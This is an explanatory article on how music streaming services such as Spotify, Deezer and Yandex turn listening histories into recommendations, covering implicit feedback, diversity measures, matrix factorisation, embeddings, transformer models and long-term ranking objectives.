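# How music recommendation and listeners' taste shape each other

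## What a streaming service records, and why people worry about it

Music streaming services such as Spotify, Apple Music and Deezer give subscribers access to tens of millions of songs. Nobody can browse a catalogue of that size, so the services recommend music by filling a home page with albums, compiling playlists for individual listeners and playing more music after an album ends. They base these recommendations largely on records of what people have already played. Listeners then play some of what the service picked, and the service records those plays too. After a few years, it is hard to tell how much of a person's listening history reflects their taste and how much reflects earlier recommendations. Musicians, politicians and researchers have asked whether this process narrows what people hear, or even changes what they like.

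### One evening's listening

A person's *listening history* is the record of what they played, skipped, saved and searched for, and when. Any Spotify user can download a copy of their own, and Spotify's *Understanding your data* lists the fields in that copy.

Suppose a listener, Anna, opens the app after dinner, types "nina sim" into the search bar and taps a Nina Simone album in the results. Spotify stores the text she typed, the date and time, the type of device and the results she interacted with. She plays the first song to the end. That adds a line to her streaming history with the track, artist and album, the time the stream ended, how many milliseconds it ran, the country and IP address, and two fields for why the track started and why it stopped. Further fields show whether she had shuffle on, whether she was offline and whether she was in a private session. (A private session hides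 listening from a user's followers. The play still goes into the history, with a flag.)

The second song bores her, and after twenty seconds she presses the next button. The new line records about 20,000 milliseconds of play, a skip flag, and the button press as the reason the song ended. She likes the third song and saves it to her library. The album ends while she is washing up, and Autoplay starts adding recommended tracks, as it does when an album or playlist ends. Five more songs play through, and each gets the same kind of line as the song she went looking for.

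These lines accumulate for as long as the account exists. A blogger named Chiang loaded one personal export into a short program and counted over 120,000 events and 217 days of playing time, or roughly two and a half minutes per event. In May 2026, Spotify marked its twentieth anniversary with a feature that let users look back over their whole history with the app, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Spotify 20 is like Wrapped* (2026). Records can be incomplete. One that the user thatdutchguy posted on Spotify's forum has a start reason and an end reason ("trackdone" for both), but its artist, album and track-identifier fields are empty.

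Anna never told the service what she thought of anything that evening. It has only *implicit feedback*, meaning evidence of preference that it infers from behaviour such as plays and skips. Film sites can use star ratings, but music services mostly can't. Hesmondhalgh, Campos Valverde and colleagues (2023) explain in *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production*, a review of existing research for the UK government, that few listeners rate songs, so developers count an uninterrupted play as mild approval and can treat adding a track to a playlist as a positive rating. Spotify says that searching, listening, skipping and saving all shape a user's "taste profile", its working interpretation of what that user likes.

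The inference is unreliable because different motives can produce the same log lines. Anna may have let those five Autoplay songs run because she liked them, or because her hands were wet. Her skipping the second song could mean that she dislikes it or that she was tired. Since September 2026, some paying listeners in the US have been able to type a note about what they want more or less of (Hypebot, *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want*, 2026), but these notes supplement a system that still relies on behaviour.

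### Chosen and recommended listening

Research on this subject depends on splitting plays into two groups. *Chosen listening* means plays the listener started by searching, opening their library or putting on their own playlist. *Recommended listening* means plays the service selected. Studies often call chosen listening "organic" and recommended listening "programmed" or "algorithmic". Anna's Nina Simone album is chosen, and her Autoplay songs are recommended.

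Some recommended listening has little to do with personalisation. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues note that human editors compile many of the most-followed playlists, such as Spotify's RapCaviar, and that everyone who opens one at a given time finds much the same songs. Discover Weekly, by contrast, is an automatic playlist that differs for every user and changes each Monday. Complaints about "the algorithm" are often about editorial playlists, but editorial and personalised playlists could do different kinds of harm. A playlist that is the same for everybody might make people's listening more alike, but it can't isolate listeners by giving each of them different music.

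Chosen and recommended plays are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Spotify's algorithms order its search results, so a search is partly a recommendation. And if Anna saves one of the Autoplay songs and plays it from her library the next morning, that play counts as chosen, although the service introduced her to the song. Counting only the plays that recommendations directly trigger leaves out this influence.

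The streaming history also limits outside researchers, because none of the fields that Spotify lists for the full version identifies the playlist or feature that led to a play. A start reason of "the previous track finished" could describe either the third song of an album that Anna picked or the third song of an Autoplay run. Spotify can evidently tell these apart, since it publishes breakdowns by source, but a researcher working from exports donated by volunteers would have to guess.

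All this matters because of the *feedback loop*, in which recommendations influence plays and those plays train the next recommendations. For example, if autoplay picks five soul songs and Anna lets them run, her history contains more soul, and the service has more reason to pick soul tomorrow. Those plays reveal something about Anna's taste, but they also reflect the service's earlier guess. She might have liked Brazilian records just as well, but the service never offered her any, so her history doesn't show whether she would.

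### How much listening this covers

Logging plays to recommend music is older than Spotify. In 2002 Richard Jones, a student at the University of Southampton, wrote Audioscrobbler, a program that logged the songs people played on their own computers and compared listeners with one another. It later merged with Last.fm, an internet radio site also started in 2002, and logging plays became known as "scrobbling". The Echo Nest, a company that grew out of the MIT Media Lab, instead analysed the sound of recordings and what people wrote about artists online. Spotify bought it in 2014, as CHOICE's *How much of your personal data does Spotify collect?* notes, and launched Discover Weekly, its first personalised playlist, a year later.

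In the prospectus for its 2018 stock-market listing, Spotify told investors that its editorial and personalised playlists together accounted for about 31% of all listening on the service, up from under 20% two years before. By that count, most listening still happened outside those playlists.

The share is higher for music that is new to the listener. Spotify defines a new-artist discovery as the first time a listener streams an artist for at least 30 seconds. In October 2023, more than half of these discoveries happened in programmed playlists, including editorial ones, and over a quarter came from three personalised sources: Autoplay, Radio (a stream of songs related to a starting point) and Mixes (playlists around an artist, mood, decade or genre). According to two other Spotify figures, about a third of discoveries come through personalised recommendation. Hypebot, a trade publication,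 reports the figure for 2024 as 35%, and Spotify's own page for artists, *Discovery Mode*, gives 33% without a year.

Thirty seconds is a low bar, though. Somebody who takes forty seconds to cross the kitchen and turn Autoplay off has "discovered" an artist. Spotify also publishes these numbers to promote Discovery Mode, a scheme in which artists and labels accept a commission on some streams in return for a better chance of recommendation, so it has a reason to make algorithmic discovery look large. (The scheme also means that what Autoplay picks for Anna isn't purely a reading of her taste.)

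Most of this activity happens in places that attract little attention. Discover Weekly produces more than 56 million new-artist discoveries a week, according to Spotify's *MADE FOR YOU, SINCE 2015*, while Spotify claims 16 billion a month across the whole service. The figures come from different dates, but a rough comparison puts the playlist's share at one or two per cent. The music that plays automatically after an album probably deserves more attention in studies of how recommendation affects listening.

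### Two fears that point in opposite directions

The best-known statement of the worry is about search engines and social networks, not music. Eli Pariser, an internet activist, coined the phrase "filter bubble" around 2010 and wrote *The Filter Bubble* (2011) about it. Pariser argued that these services infer who a person is from past clicks, show whatever fits and keep refining the fit, so that each user sees a private selection of the world and seldom learns what was removed. In one illustration, two friends searched Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 uprising, and only one got prominent results about the revolution. This was thin evidence even then. The journalist Jacob Weisberg asked five people with different politics to run the same searches and found only minor differences.

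Pariser worried about citizens who no longer share a set of facts, and it isn't obvious that a society needs to share a set of songs. But the same mechanism can apply to music, because a streaming service also guesses what a person will like, serves it and adjusts its guesses. In music, a *filter bubble* would mean personalised selection narrowing what a person comes across, and listeners do complain of something like it. Liz Pelly, a journalist and critic of Spotify, told the Californian public broadcaster KQED that she commonly hears from users that "the recommendations have gotten a lot more boring" over time and now return music they have already played. People who complain to a known critic are not a random sample of listeners.

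In 2021 the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee reported on the economics of music streaming. Several submissions had warned that algorithms could "reduce new music discovery, homogenise taste and disempower self-releasing artists". The committee also reported a concern that if services base recommendations on global play counts, large countries that favour their own artists could skew recommendations elsewhere towards those artists. It asked the government to commission research, and the review by Hesmondhalgh and colleagues was the first stage of the response.

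They could not settle the matter because, as of 2023, they found very little public research on how streaming companies' systems operate in practice or affect listeners. Computer scientists had mostly run simulations on limited data, or had worked inside the companies on data nobody else could check. Critics in the humanities asked broader questions, often with little concrete evidence. In newer work on national music, the University of Melbourne's *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* describes an analysis, in February 2025, of 2.27 million tracks and 5,000 playlists from seven English-speaking countries. Algorithmic playlists for Australia relied heavily on global listening patterns and were less likely than editorial ones to include regional music. The analysis covered what the playlists contain, not what Australians actually play.

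These two fears imply opposite outcomes, although people often treat them as one. Listeners will drift apart into separate niches if Pariser is right about music, but converge on the same few things if the submissions to the committee are right. A measurement that supports one prediction may well count against the other.

### Three kinds of diversity

It helps to distinguish three quantities. *Individual diversity* is how varied one person's listening is. *Collective diversity* is how evenly all listeners' combined plays are spread across the catalogue. *Between-listener difference* is how much listening differs from person to person.

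In a hypothetical world with four listeners and four artists, A, B, C and D, each listener at first plays only one artist, and each plays a different one. Then a recommender starts promoting A and B, and soon all four listeners split their time equally between those two.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listener 1 | A | A, B |
| Listener 2 | B | A, B |
| Listener 3 | C | A, B |
| Listener 4 | D | A, B |
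| Individual diversity (artists per listener) | 1 | 2 |
| Collective diversity (artists with any plays) | 4, with a quarter of plays each | 2, with half of plays each |
| Between-listener difference (pairs with no artist in common) | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Every listener has broader habits than before, and a company could truthfully advertise that its recommender doubled the variety in people's listening. But C and D have lost their entire audience, and the four listeners have become indistinguishable. Their listening has been homogenised, even though none of them is in a bubble.

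If the example runs in reverse, listeners who all played A and B end up playing a different artist each, which is roughly what Pariser feared. Individual diversity halves, and the difference between listeners goes from zero to its maximum. Yet collective diversity rises, so someone who looked only at total plays per artist would think things had improved. The totals can also stay the same. If four people who each split their time evenly among the same four artists switch to playing a different one each, every artist still gets a quarter of the plays.

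Counting artists is a crude measure because A and B might sound nearly identical. Instead, researchers often measure the distance between songs in an embedding, a set of coordinates that places similar songs close together. The three quantities can still change independently with this measure, so a claim that recommendation "reduces diversity" is ambiguous unless the author specifies which one fell.

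### Narrowing, changing and approving

Even a perfect measure of diversity would describe only what people play. Suppose that a year later Anna, who used to play both punk and quiet piano jazz, plays almost nothing but the jazz. Her listening has narrowed, but her taste may not have changed. She might enjoy punk as much as ever but no longer come across it, in which case one good reminder would get her playing it again.

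Or she might put on an old favourite and find that she no longer enjoys it. This is *preference drift*, a change over time in what a person likes, whatever the cause. People's tastes drift anyway as they age, move and make new friends. The part of the drift caused by the recommender is the *induced preference shift*. To isolate it, one would need to know what Anna would have come to like without the recommender.

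Anna may be delighted with her quiet evenings, or she may have meant to keep exploring and feel that the app made it too easy to stop. Her listening history is a poor guide to her *considered preference*, which is what she would endorse on reflection, because she could have played exactly the same music in either case.

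## How a listening history becomes a recommendation

To recommend music, a streaming service has to turn a log of plays into numbers, use the numbers to find songs that might suit the listener, and put those songs in order. Engineers call the finding *candidate generation* and the ordering *ranking*. Shivam Verma, who leads work on user representations at Spotify, explains in *Personalization in the Era of LLMs* that candidate generation cuts millions of items to a few hundred, and one or more ranking models then sort those into the final list. Splitting the work saves computing, since a service can't run its most elaborate model on 100 million tracks every time somebody opens the app. But a song that isn't picked as a candidate can't reach the final list, even if the ranking model would have scored it highly.

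### Turning plays into numbers

*Collaborative filtering* predicts what one person will like from what many people have consumed, without any description of the items. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a standard version, built to recommend TV shows from anonymised viewing records. The method works for songs with little change.

Listening histories can be arranged in a table with a row for every listener, a column for every song and a play count in each cell. Nearly all the counts are zero. *Matrix factorisation* replaces the table with a short list of numbers for each listener, x, and another for each song, y, typically 20 to 200 numbers long. To predict whether a listener likes a song, the service multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This sum, the inner product x · y, should be near 1 for songs the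 listener likes and near 0 for the rest.

Songs with a play count of zero are hard to interpret. A system that uses star ratings can ignore unrated films, because the ratings include bad ones. Play counts contain no clear dislikes, so a system that ignored unplayed songs would have only positive examples. But Anna, whose log shows an evening of Nina Simone and Autoplay, hasn't played most songs because she has never heard of them.

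Hu and colleagues deal with this by separating preference from confidence. If r is the number of times a listener has played a song, the preference p is 1 when r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that preference is c = 1 + αr, and α = 40 worked well in their experiments. An unplayed song therefore gets a confidence of 1, a song played once gets 41, and a song played ten times gets 401. The method then looks for the listener and song vectors that make this total as small as possible:

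Σ cᵤᵢ (pᵤᵢ − xᵤ · yᵢ)² + λ (Σ ‖xᵤ‖² + Σ ‖yᵢ‖²)

The first sum runs over every pair of listener u and song i, including the pairs with no plays. Each term is the squared gap between preference and prediction, multiplied by the confidence. The part after λ penalises large numbers in the vectors, which keeps them from fitting chance patterns in the data.

If the prediction for a song that Anna has played ten times is 0.5, the error adds 401 × 0.25, or about 100, to the total. The same prediction for a song she has never played adds only 0.25. Recommendation depends on this smaller penalty, because the training target for every unplayed song is zero, even though she would enjoy some of those songs. Suppose thousands of people play both Nina Simone and Bill Withers, while Anna has played only Simone. To fit those people's listening histories, the method has to give Withers numbers like Simone's.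 Anna's numbers have to produce a high score for Simone, so they also produce a high score for Withers, which adds little to the total. The service recommends the available songs with the highest scores.

A service with 100 million listeners and 10 million songs has a quadrillion listener-song pairs to consider. Hu and colleagues make this manageable by alternating between two steps. They hold the song vectors fixed and solve one equation for each listener, then hold the listener vectors fixed and solve for the songs. About ten rounds are usually enough, and rearranging the algebra keeps the computing time proportional to the number of pairs with recorded plays.

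Repeat plays raise the confidence weight but leave the preference p unchanged, since people may watch the film they love most only once and a series they quite like every week. A single play sets p to 1, even if it was an Autoplay song that Anna let run because her hands were wet. Hu and colleagues also got good results from a confidence weight that grows with the logarithm of the play count r, so that the hundredth play adds far less than the second.

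### Song embeddings and taste vectors

The song vectors in matrix factorisation are one kind of embedding. Spotify has also learned embeddings from playlists. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) describes the system in use in 2019, which was based on word2vec, a language-processing technique that learns word vectors by predicting words from their neighbours. Spotify treated each playlist as a document and each song as a word. The model was given a run of songs with the middle one missing and had to predict the missing song, so songs that fitted the same gaps ended up with similar vectors. For example, the vector for "Yesterday" by the Beatles is close to the one for John Lennon's "Imagine".

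Spotify trained this model on more than 850 million playlists, most of them made by users, after discarding those that were too short, too long or out of date. The model represented each song with 40 numbers, and Spotify retrained it every day to include new songs.

Anderson and colleagues place each listener in the same space as the songs by averaging the vectors of the songs the person played in a given period, counting a song once for each play. They call this average the listener's *taste vector*. They compare it with a song's vector using *cosine similarity*, the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

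An embedding of this kind reflects how people group songs rather than how the songs sound. For *Project Qualia*, Mohammed, Rahman and Arachchige (2026) trained a word2vec model on 531.6 million plays from Last.fm. Because people often play several songs by one artist in a row, a song's position in the embedding depended mostly on its artist. The researchers had to subtract each artist's average position before they could look for subtler similarities. Listeners may also move between very different genres over time, so *Item-Item Music Recommendations With Side Information* (2017) proposes pairing only songs that a person played close together in time.

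Recommenders can also do some of the grouping themselves. To teach its system which tracks are alike, the Russian service Yandex Music used 20 million pairs of same-artist tracks that people had listened to and at least 220 million pairs that its own recommender had served together, according to Yandex's *Sona Technical Report* (2026). Past recommendations can therefore influence later ones by changing which songs the system treats as alike, as well as by changing each person's listening history.

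### The trouble with averages

A second listener, Ben, plays folk during the day and recordings of rain to fall asleep. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, each song in this example has two numbers instead of 40. Folk songs are at (1, 0) and sleep sounds are at (0, 1). Ben has 60 folk plays and 40 sleep plays, so his taste vector is (0.6, 0.4). The catalogue also contains a song that Ben has never played at (0.8, 0.6), perhaps a quiet ballad over the sound of rain.

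| Plays included | Taste vector | Similarity to folk | Similarity to sleep sounds | Similarity to the in-between song |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.998 |
| Folk only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

With all his plays included, the best match by a wide margin is a kind of music that Ben never chose. He might love it, or he might find it too drowsy to play in the kitchen and too wordy to fall asleep to. If the service leaves out the sleep plays, folk comes first again and the in-between song drops to 0.8.

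Matrix factorisation can make the same mistake. If the three song positions stay fixed, α is 40 and λ is small, Ben's best-fitting vector is very nearly (1, 1), because folk and sleep sounds both have a preference of 1 and enormous confidence behind it. The in-between song then scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, against 1 for the music he does play. (In the full method the song positions would move too, so this is only a sketch.)

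It is less clear how much this harms real recommendations. *Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* (Fazelnia, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes Spotify's more elaborate successor. The newer system takes in two embeddings for each track, one from the audio and one from playlists, and combines them separately over the listener's past week, month and six months. It adds data such as country, devices and, for new users, the artists they picked when signing up. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns by trying to rebuild its inputs from a compressed version, reduces all this to 120 numbers. Candidate generators and ranking models across Spotify then use these numbers.

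When Fazelnia, Koh and colleagues predicted what established users would play in the next seven days, this system was only 1.8% more accurate than plain averages of song embeddings, but it beat a form of matrix factorisation by 15.2%. Averages therefore did rather well, although the test was an easy one for them. A classifier had to distinguish songs that people went on to play from songs drawn at random, and even Ben's muddled vector is closer to folk than to most of a large catalogue. This test wouldn't show whether the service keeps offering him rainy ballads.

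### Using the order of plays

Averages also discard order. Ben's plays look contradictory when pooled, but in sequence folk mostly follows folk and rain follows rain. One remedy is to divide the history into sessions. *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (2021) does this for 200,000 paying Spotify users in April and May 2019, starting a new session wherever at least 20 minutes passed without music. Each session gets its own average, plus separate averages for played and skipped tracks, along with the hour, weekday and device. Ben's rain recordings would then appear as sessions that start around eleven at night, and the service could learn to predict them at that hour and not at breakfast.

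Newer systems use *transformers*, the type of neural network behind language models. They rely on attention, which gives each item in a sequence a weight that depends on the other items. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that most large platforms have moved from collaborative filtering to models that take order into account. In the form the paper describes, attention combines the vectors of a sequence of songs into one vector, and the service picks the songs most similar to it. If Ben has just played three folk songs, such a model might put 95% of the weight on folk. The resulting vector, (0.95, 0.05), has a similarity of 0.999 to folk and 0.83 to the in-between song.

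Yandex has taken this further with Sona, a single transformer that reads up to 8,192 of a listener's past events. Each event includes the track, the artist, the track's length, how much of it the person played and whether they liked it, with flags for smart speakers and for plays from an "organic" feed. Sona outputs a scored list of tracks. It replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the ranking models behind them, which had used hundreds of hand-designed features.

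Yandex compared Sona with the old system in a live experiment on My Vibe, a continuous stream that listeners can start on a smart speaker without naming an artist, genre or mood. With Sona, likes rose by 11.42%, listening time by 6.30% and the number of active users by 4.53%. This is stronger evidence than a test on old logs, because people in the experiment heard different music. But the experiment covers one product and measures how much people listened better than what they thought of the music.

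The system also picks up new behaviour quickly. Half the time, a model trained on a listening event is released within 45 minutes of that event.

### Language models that recommend

A language model writes by choosing one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. A catalogue of 100 million songs is too big for that vocabulary, and it changes every day. *Semantic IDs* avoid this problem by representing each item as a short code. In *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify*, D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues (2026) start with an embedding of a podcast episode's title and description. They find the nearest of 256 cluster centres, record its number and subtract that centre from the embedding. They repeat the process on the remainder until they have four numbers, such as 13, 65, 188 and 7. This adds 1,024 tokens to the vocabulary, 256 for each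 of the four positions, which can form more than four billion codes.

The first numbers in a code describe a broad region, and the later ones add finer detail. In an example from Verma's talk, Ariana Grande and Bruno Mars have six-number codes that share the first two numbers because both artists make pop. According to *Semantic IDs for Music Recommendation* (2025), four numbers with 64 possible values each can distinguish about 16 million songs. The paper adds an extra number to break ties.

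Spotify's podcast system, GLIDE, takes the codes of recently played episodes, a few words about the listener (such as country and favourite topics), the listener's long-term vector and an instruction in ordinary language, which can specify familiar or unfamiliar shows. It outputs the codes of candidate episodes, which go to a separate ranking model. In live tests, GLIDE raised listening to shows outside people's current habits by up to 5.4% and discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%. These gains may not carry over to music, because song titles give much less information about content than podcast titles and descriptions do.

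Another, broader Spotify model, NEO, can search, recommend and explain because it takes in text mixed with item codes and puts out text, codes or both (De Nadai, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning*). In tests on a catalogue of more than 10 million items, it beat specialised models, but only on recorded data.

Spotify now has what it calls a foundation model for recommendation. In *AI Product Management at Spotify*, by Lindström, Vohra and Corona, Divita Vohra describes it as a language model that is designed to refer to real items on the service and that many product teams build on. Henrik Lindström adds that a new architecture has to run alongside systems that already work. The older pipeline of candidates and rankers is still in use, and so is the taste vector, which GLIDE takes as one of its inputs.

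Spotify also has a language model write a short English profile of each listener's taste, covering music, podcasts, audiobooks and listening rhythms. The model works from summaries of what a person plays over several time spans, what they hide and when they listen. In *Textual User Taste*, Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues (2026) found that these profiles predict future listening slightly less well than the numerical vectors, and that using both together works best. The improvement was small, and only about 30% of users got better predictions than with the vectors alone.

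Text lets people correct the system to some extent. When the researchers added a request such as "more jazz" to a profile, the share of top recommendations that fitted the request rose from 56% to 74%. Asking for "no electronic music" led to more electronic music being recommended, because the text embedding captured the topic but not the "no".

Deezer has published more modest uses of language models. *Text2Playlist* (2025) describes a system that turns a written request into a playlist. It finds tracks that match the request, sorts them by cosine similarity to the listener's vector, and has a language model choose the ones that fit best while keeping a variety of artists. In *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model uses data about Deezer's personalised Daily Mix playlists to caption each one. A Deezer user may therefore read a language model's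 caption above songs that other methods chose. *Transformers Meet ACT-R* (2024), which also uses Deezer's data, combines a transformer with a psychological model of memory to predict repeat listening.

### How much of the past to use

*Do Loyal Users Enjoy Better Recommendations?* (2022) compared users with many recorded interactions to users with few and found that a longer record didn't make recommendations more accurate. The paper attributes this to some old interactions not helping to predict recent choices.

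Yandex's 2026 design, Sona, is consistent with that. It runs only the latest 2,048 events through all its layers and processes the older 6,144 much more lightly. This kept most of the performance of a full transformer with about half the computation. The Spotify users in the 2019 sample played roughly 36 tracks a day. At that pace, 2,048 events cover about two months, and all 8,192 cover about seven and a half. The personal Spotify export that Chiang analysed had over 120,000 events, so Sona's full window would hold less than 7% of it.

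A service might prefer a short window because a lifetime average can be dominated by old phases. Someone who played 9,000 metal songs as a teenager and 1,000 jazz songs last month has a lifetime average that is 90% metal, while a one-month window contains no metal at all. The short window describes her better if she has lost interest in metal for good, but not if she returns to it every winter. In December, a short window may also make Christmas carols look like her main taste.

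Spotify's 2024 system uses listening from the past week, month and six months side by side, which lets later models respond to a new interest without losing the old ones. GLIDE instead counts a podcast as a current habit if the person has listened to it for at least ten minutes in the past 28 days. Tests that score predictions of the next few days tend to favour recent plays, and they are a poor way to judge whether a system can recommend a record that somebody wants to hear once a year.

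A long history may also belong to more than one person. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2014) examined 54,000 Netflix accounts with more than 500 ratings each and, from the ratings alone, identified 4,072 as shared with high confidence. It warned that recommendations for such an account may suit neither person. The folk and the rain in Ben's table could equally come from two flatmates, and the in-between song would still score 0.998.

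*Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) describes earlier methods that first try to separate the people sharing an account, for instance by assuming they use the service at different times. That assumption would fail for a couple who listen together. Shared accounts are still difficult enough that Spotify's researchers included them among about 50 stress tests for its written taste profiles in 2026.

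Background listening distorts a profile even when only one person uses the account. *Modeling Activity-Driven Music Listening with PACE* (2024) gives the example of a student who puts on music to concentrate and chooses something quite different for leisure or for friends. Sleep sounds are an extreme case because they run for hours while nobody is awake to skip them. If each rain recording lasts three minutes, Ben's 40 sleep plays amount to two hours. A full eight-hour night would be 160 plays, against his 60 of folk, and would lower the similarity between his taste vector and folk from 0.83 to 0.35.

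To help tell these uses apart, PACE builds the listener's vector from patterns that recur through the week. Rain played at eleven every night is easy to recognise. A playlist Ben puts on for a single party is harder, because it has no regular time slot and may contain nothing he would play for himself.

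## What the ranking is trained to maximise

Once candidate generation has cut the catalogue to a few hundred songs, a ranking model puts them in order. To train the model, engineers first have to decide what counts as a good result. They choose something Anna's log records, such as whether she played a song for at least 30 seconds, and train the model to predict that. They can't use whether she liked the song, because the log doesn't record it.

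*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes how Spotify did this for podcasts. Each training example is a past recommendation, recorded as the listener's vector, the podcast's vector, context such as the time of day, and a label that is 1 if the person clicked and listened and 0 otherwise. A neural network uses the vectors and context to predict the probability p that the person listens. The penalty is −log p if they listened and −log(1 − p) if they didn't, so a prediction of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 when the person listens and 2.3 when they don't. Training makes the total penalty as small as possible. The service then shows the podcast with the highest predicted probability of a listen.

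### What each signal measures

Music services can choose among several targets of this kind, and each of them can occur when the listener doesn't much like the song.

| Target | What it captures | How it can happen without liking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A play past 30 seconds | The listener didn't reject the song at once | The phone is in another room |
| Completion | The song held up to the end | The listener is asleep, or the song is only two minutes long |
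| No skip | Nothing annoyed the listener enough to act | The listener is driving or washing up |
| A save | The listener took a deliberate step to keep the song | The song is for a party, or for checking later |
| A return next week | The listener came back on another occasion | The same playlist runs every night or in a shop |

Using several targets together doesn't necessarily help, because a phone left playing unattended can meet four of the five. Ben's full night of rain recordings produces 160 plays past 30 seconds, 160 completions and no skips, and he comes back the next evening. He may well value the recordings, but a ranker that learns from these plays could overestimate how much he wants to hear them at breakfast. Saves are harder to produce by accident, though plenty of people love songs they never save. Skips can mislead too. Someone may skip a favourite song because they heard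 it an hour ago.

Different parts of an app can also have different targets. In Lindström and colleagues' account of Spotify in 2026, Divita Vohra says the teams using the company's recommendation model have their own metrics, and that the model has to serve different definitions of a good recommendation.

### Combining signals into a score

A ranker can predict several actions at once, multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results. Suppose the service is choosing Anna's next Autoplay song from a soft piano piece and an unusual soul record, with this score:

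score = P(completes) + w × P(saves) − P(skips)

| | Piano piece | Soul record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that Anna completes it | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Chance that she saves it | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Chance that she skips it | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Score if w = 2 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Score if w = 10 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

The piano piece ranks first when a save is worth two completions, and the soul record ranks first when a save is worth ten. The order changes at w = 5. The predictions about Anna are the same in both cases, so better predictions wouldn't settle which song to play. Somebody has to decide how many completions a save is worth.

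A company can try several weights in live experiments and keep the best, but it needs a measure to choose between them. If it uses total minutes over the following week, it will probably choose weights that favour the piano piece. It may choose different weights if it measures whether people still use the service after two months, but then it has to wait two months for the results.

### Predicting the next sixty days

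Maystre and colleagues tried to make the ranker itself account for long-term listening. They argue that the podcasts people are most likely to try once are often not the ones they keep listening to, so a ranker trained on first plays will recommend too many shows that people don't stick with.

It is hard to fix this by training on whether a person is still subscribing after 60 days, or on how much they listen in that time. One recommendation makes up a tiny part of two months with an app, so its effect is hard to separate from the noise. Maystre and colleagues compare the problem to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. It is also hard to tell which feature deserves credit. A listener might find a podcast through search, forget it and pick it up again from the home page, and separate teams run those features.

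Their method comes from *reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning about choosing actions for their cumulative reward. The action here is a recommendation, and the reward is one point for every day on which the listener plays an item at all. The *Q-value* of a recommendation is the total reward to expect if the service makes it now and afterwards carries on as before. To make this quantity easier to estimate, Maystre and colleagues assume that recommending a podcast affects future listening to that podcast and nothing else. With some further assumptions, and leaving out a term that is the same for every podcast, the Q-value becomes:

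[P(listen if recommended) − P(listen if not)] × [1 + V(after a listen) − V(after no listen)]

V is the service's estimate of how many future days the person will play the podcast. The first bracket is the recommendation's effect on today's listening, and the second is the total effect of a listen today. In tests on recorded data, a method with this structure needed up to 120,000 times less data than a generic one.

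The formula is simpler for podcasts the person has never tried. Spotify selected recommendations for one group of users but withheld them, and those users were about a tenth as likely to discover the podcasts as users who saw the recommendations. Both subtracted terms are therefore close to zero, and the score is roughly P × (1 + V). Maystre and colleagues call P *clickiness* and V *stickiness*. If a celebrity interview show has a 10% chance of a first listen and two expected return days, it scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. A history podcast with a 6% chance and eight return days scores 0.06 × 9 = 0.54, so it ranks higher even though the person is less likely to click on it.

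To estimate a podcast's stickiness, Spotify took everyone who had first played it more than 60 days earlier and counted on how many of the 59 days after that first play each person returned. It then fitted a second vector for the podcast so that multiplying it by a listener's taste vector predicts this count.

Spotify tested the method in two live experiments. The first covered a banner on the home screen in twelve countries. Each user got one recommendation from a list of 3 to 74 shows, and Spotify followed their listening for 60 days. For 37% of users, the old ranker, the new one and two simpler variants all picked the same show. Among the rest, the new ranker increased listening to the recommended show by 81% in minutes and 32% in active days, while the number of people who tried the show at all went down. These are large effects, but they concern minutes with a single podcast. (Editors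 had also limited the list to shows that were original and exclusive to Spotify, so the ranker was finding each listener's best match among the company's own productions.)

The second experiment ran for nine weeks on a shelf called "Shows you might like", with tens of thousands of eligible podcasts. By the eighth week, people in the new group were listening to 1.7% more podcast minutes across the whole app. The number who had made at least one lasting discovery rose by 5.4%. A discovery counted as lasting if the person played the new show on three or more days, for at least two hours in total. This is better evidence that the method changes habits, because the extra listening didn't just replace other podcasts. It could still have replaced music, because the experiment measured only podcast listening.

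The subtracted terms matter much more for familiar podcasts. A person who plays a news podcast every morning will probably play it tomorrow whether or not the app recommends it. In recorded data on three podcasts, Maystre and colleagues found that recommendations often had the largest predicted gains for people who had listened only a little. They hadn't tested this part in a live experiment. If the same holds for music, recommending somebody's current favourite achieves very little, even though the play that follows looks like a success.

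### Forecasting from the first few days

A target that takes 60 days to measure isn't available for a podcast released last week. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) addressed this by forecasting the 60-day result from the data recorded so far.

They describe each podcast by a curve showing the share of new listeners who play it on each day after discovering it. From 200 older podcasts, they learned what these curves usually look like and how closely the early days predict the later ones. The forecast for a new podcast starts at the usual curve, and the model revises it as data comes in. With a single early figure, the revision would be:

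forecast = usual total + k × (early listening − usual early listening)

The multiplier k is larger when early listening predicts the total well, and smaller when few people have tried the podcast and the early figure is noisy. Suppose the usual total is 3.4 days, the median in the data, and new listeners usually return on 0.8 days in the first week. If they return to a new podcast on 1.2 days and k is 3, the forecast rises to 3.4 + 3 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 4.6 days. (The first-week figures and k are invented.) The full model does this for every day at once and tracks how uncertain the forecast is.

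Given enough listeners, the first eight days of listening accounted for half of the variation between podcasts in average stickiness, and the first month accounted for 95%.

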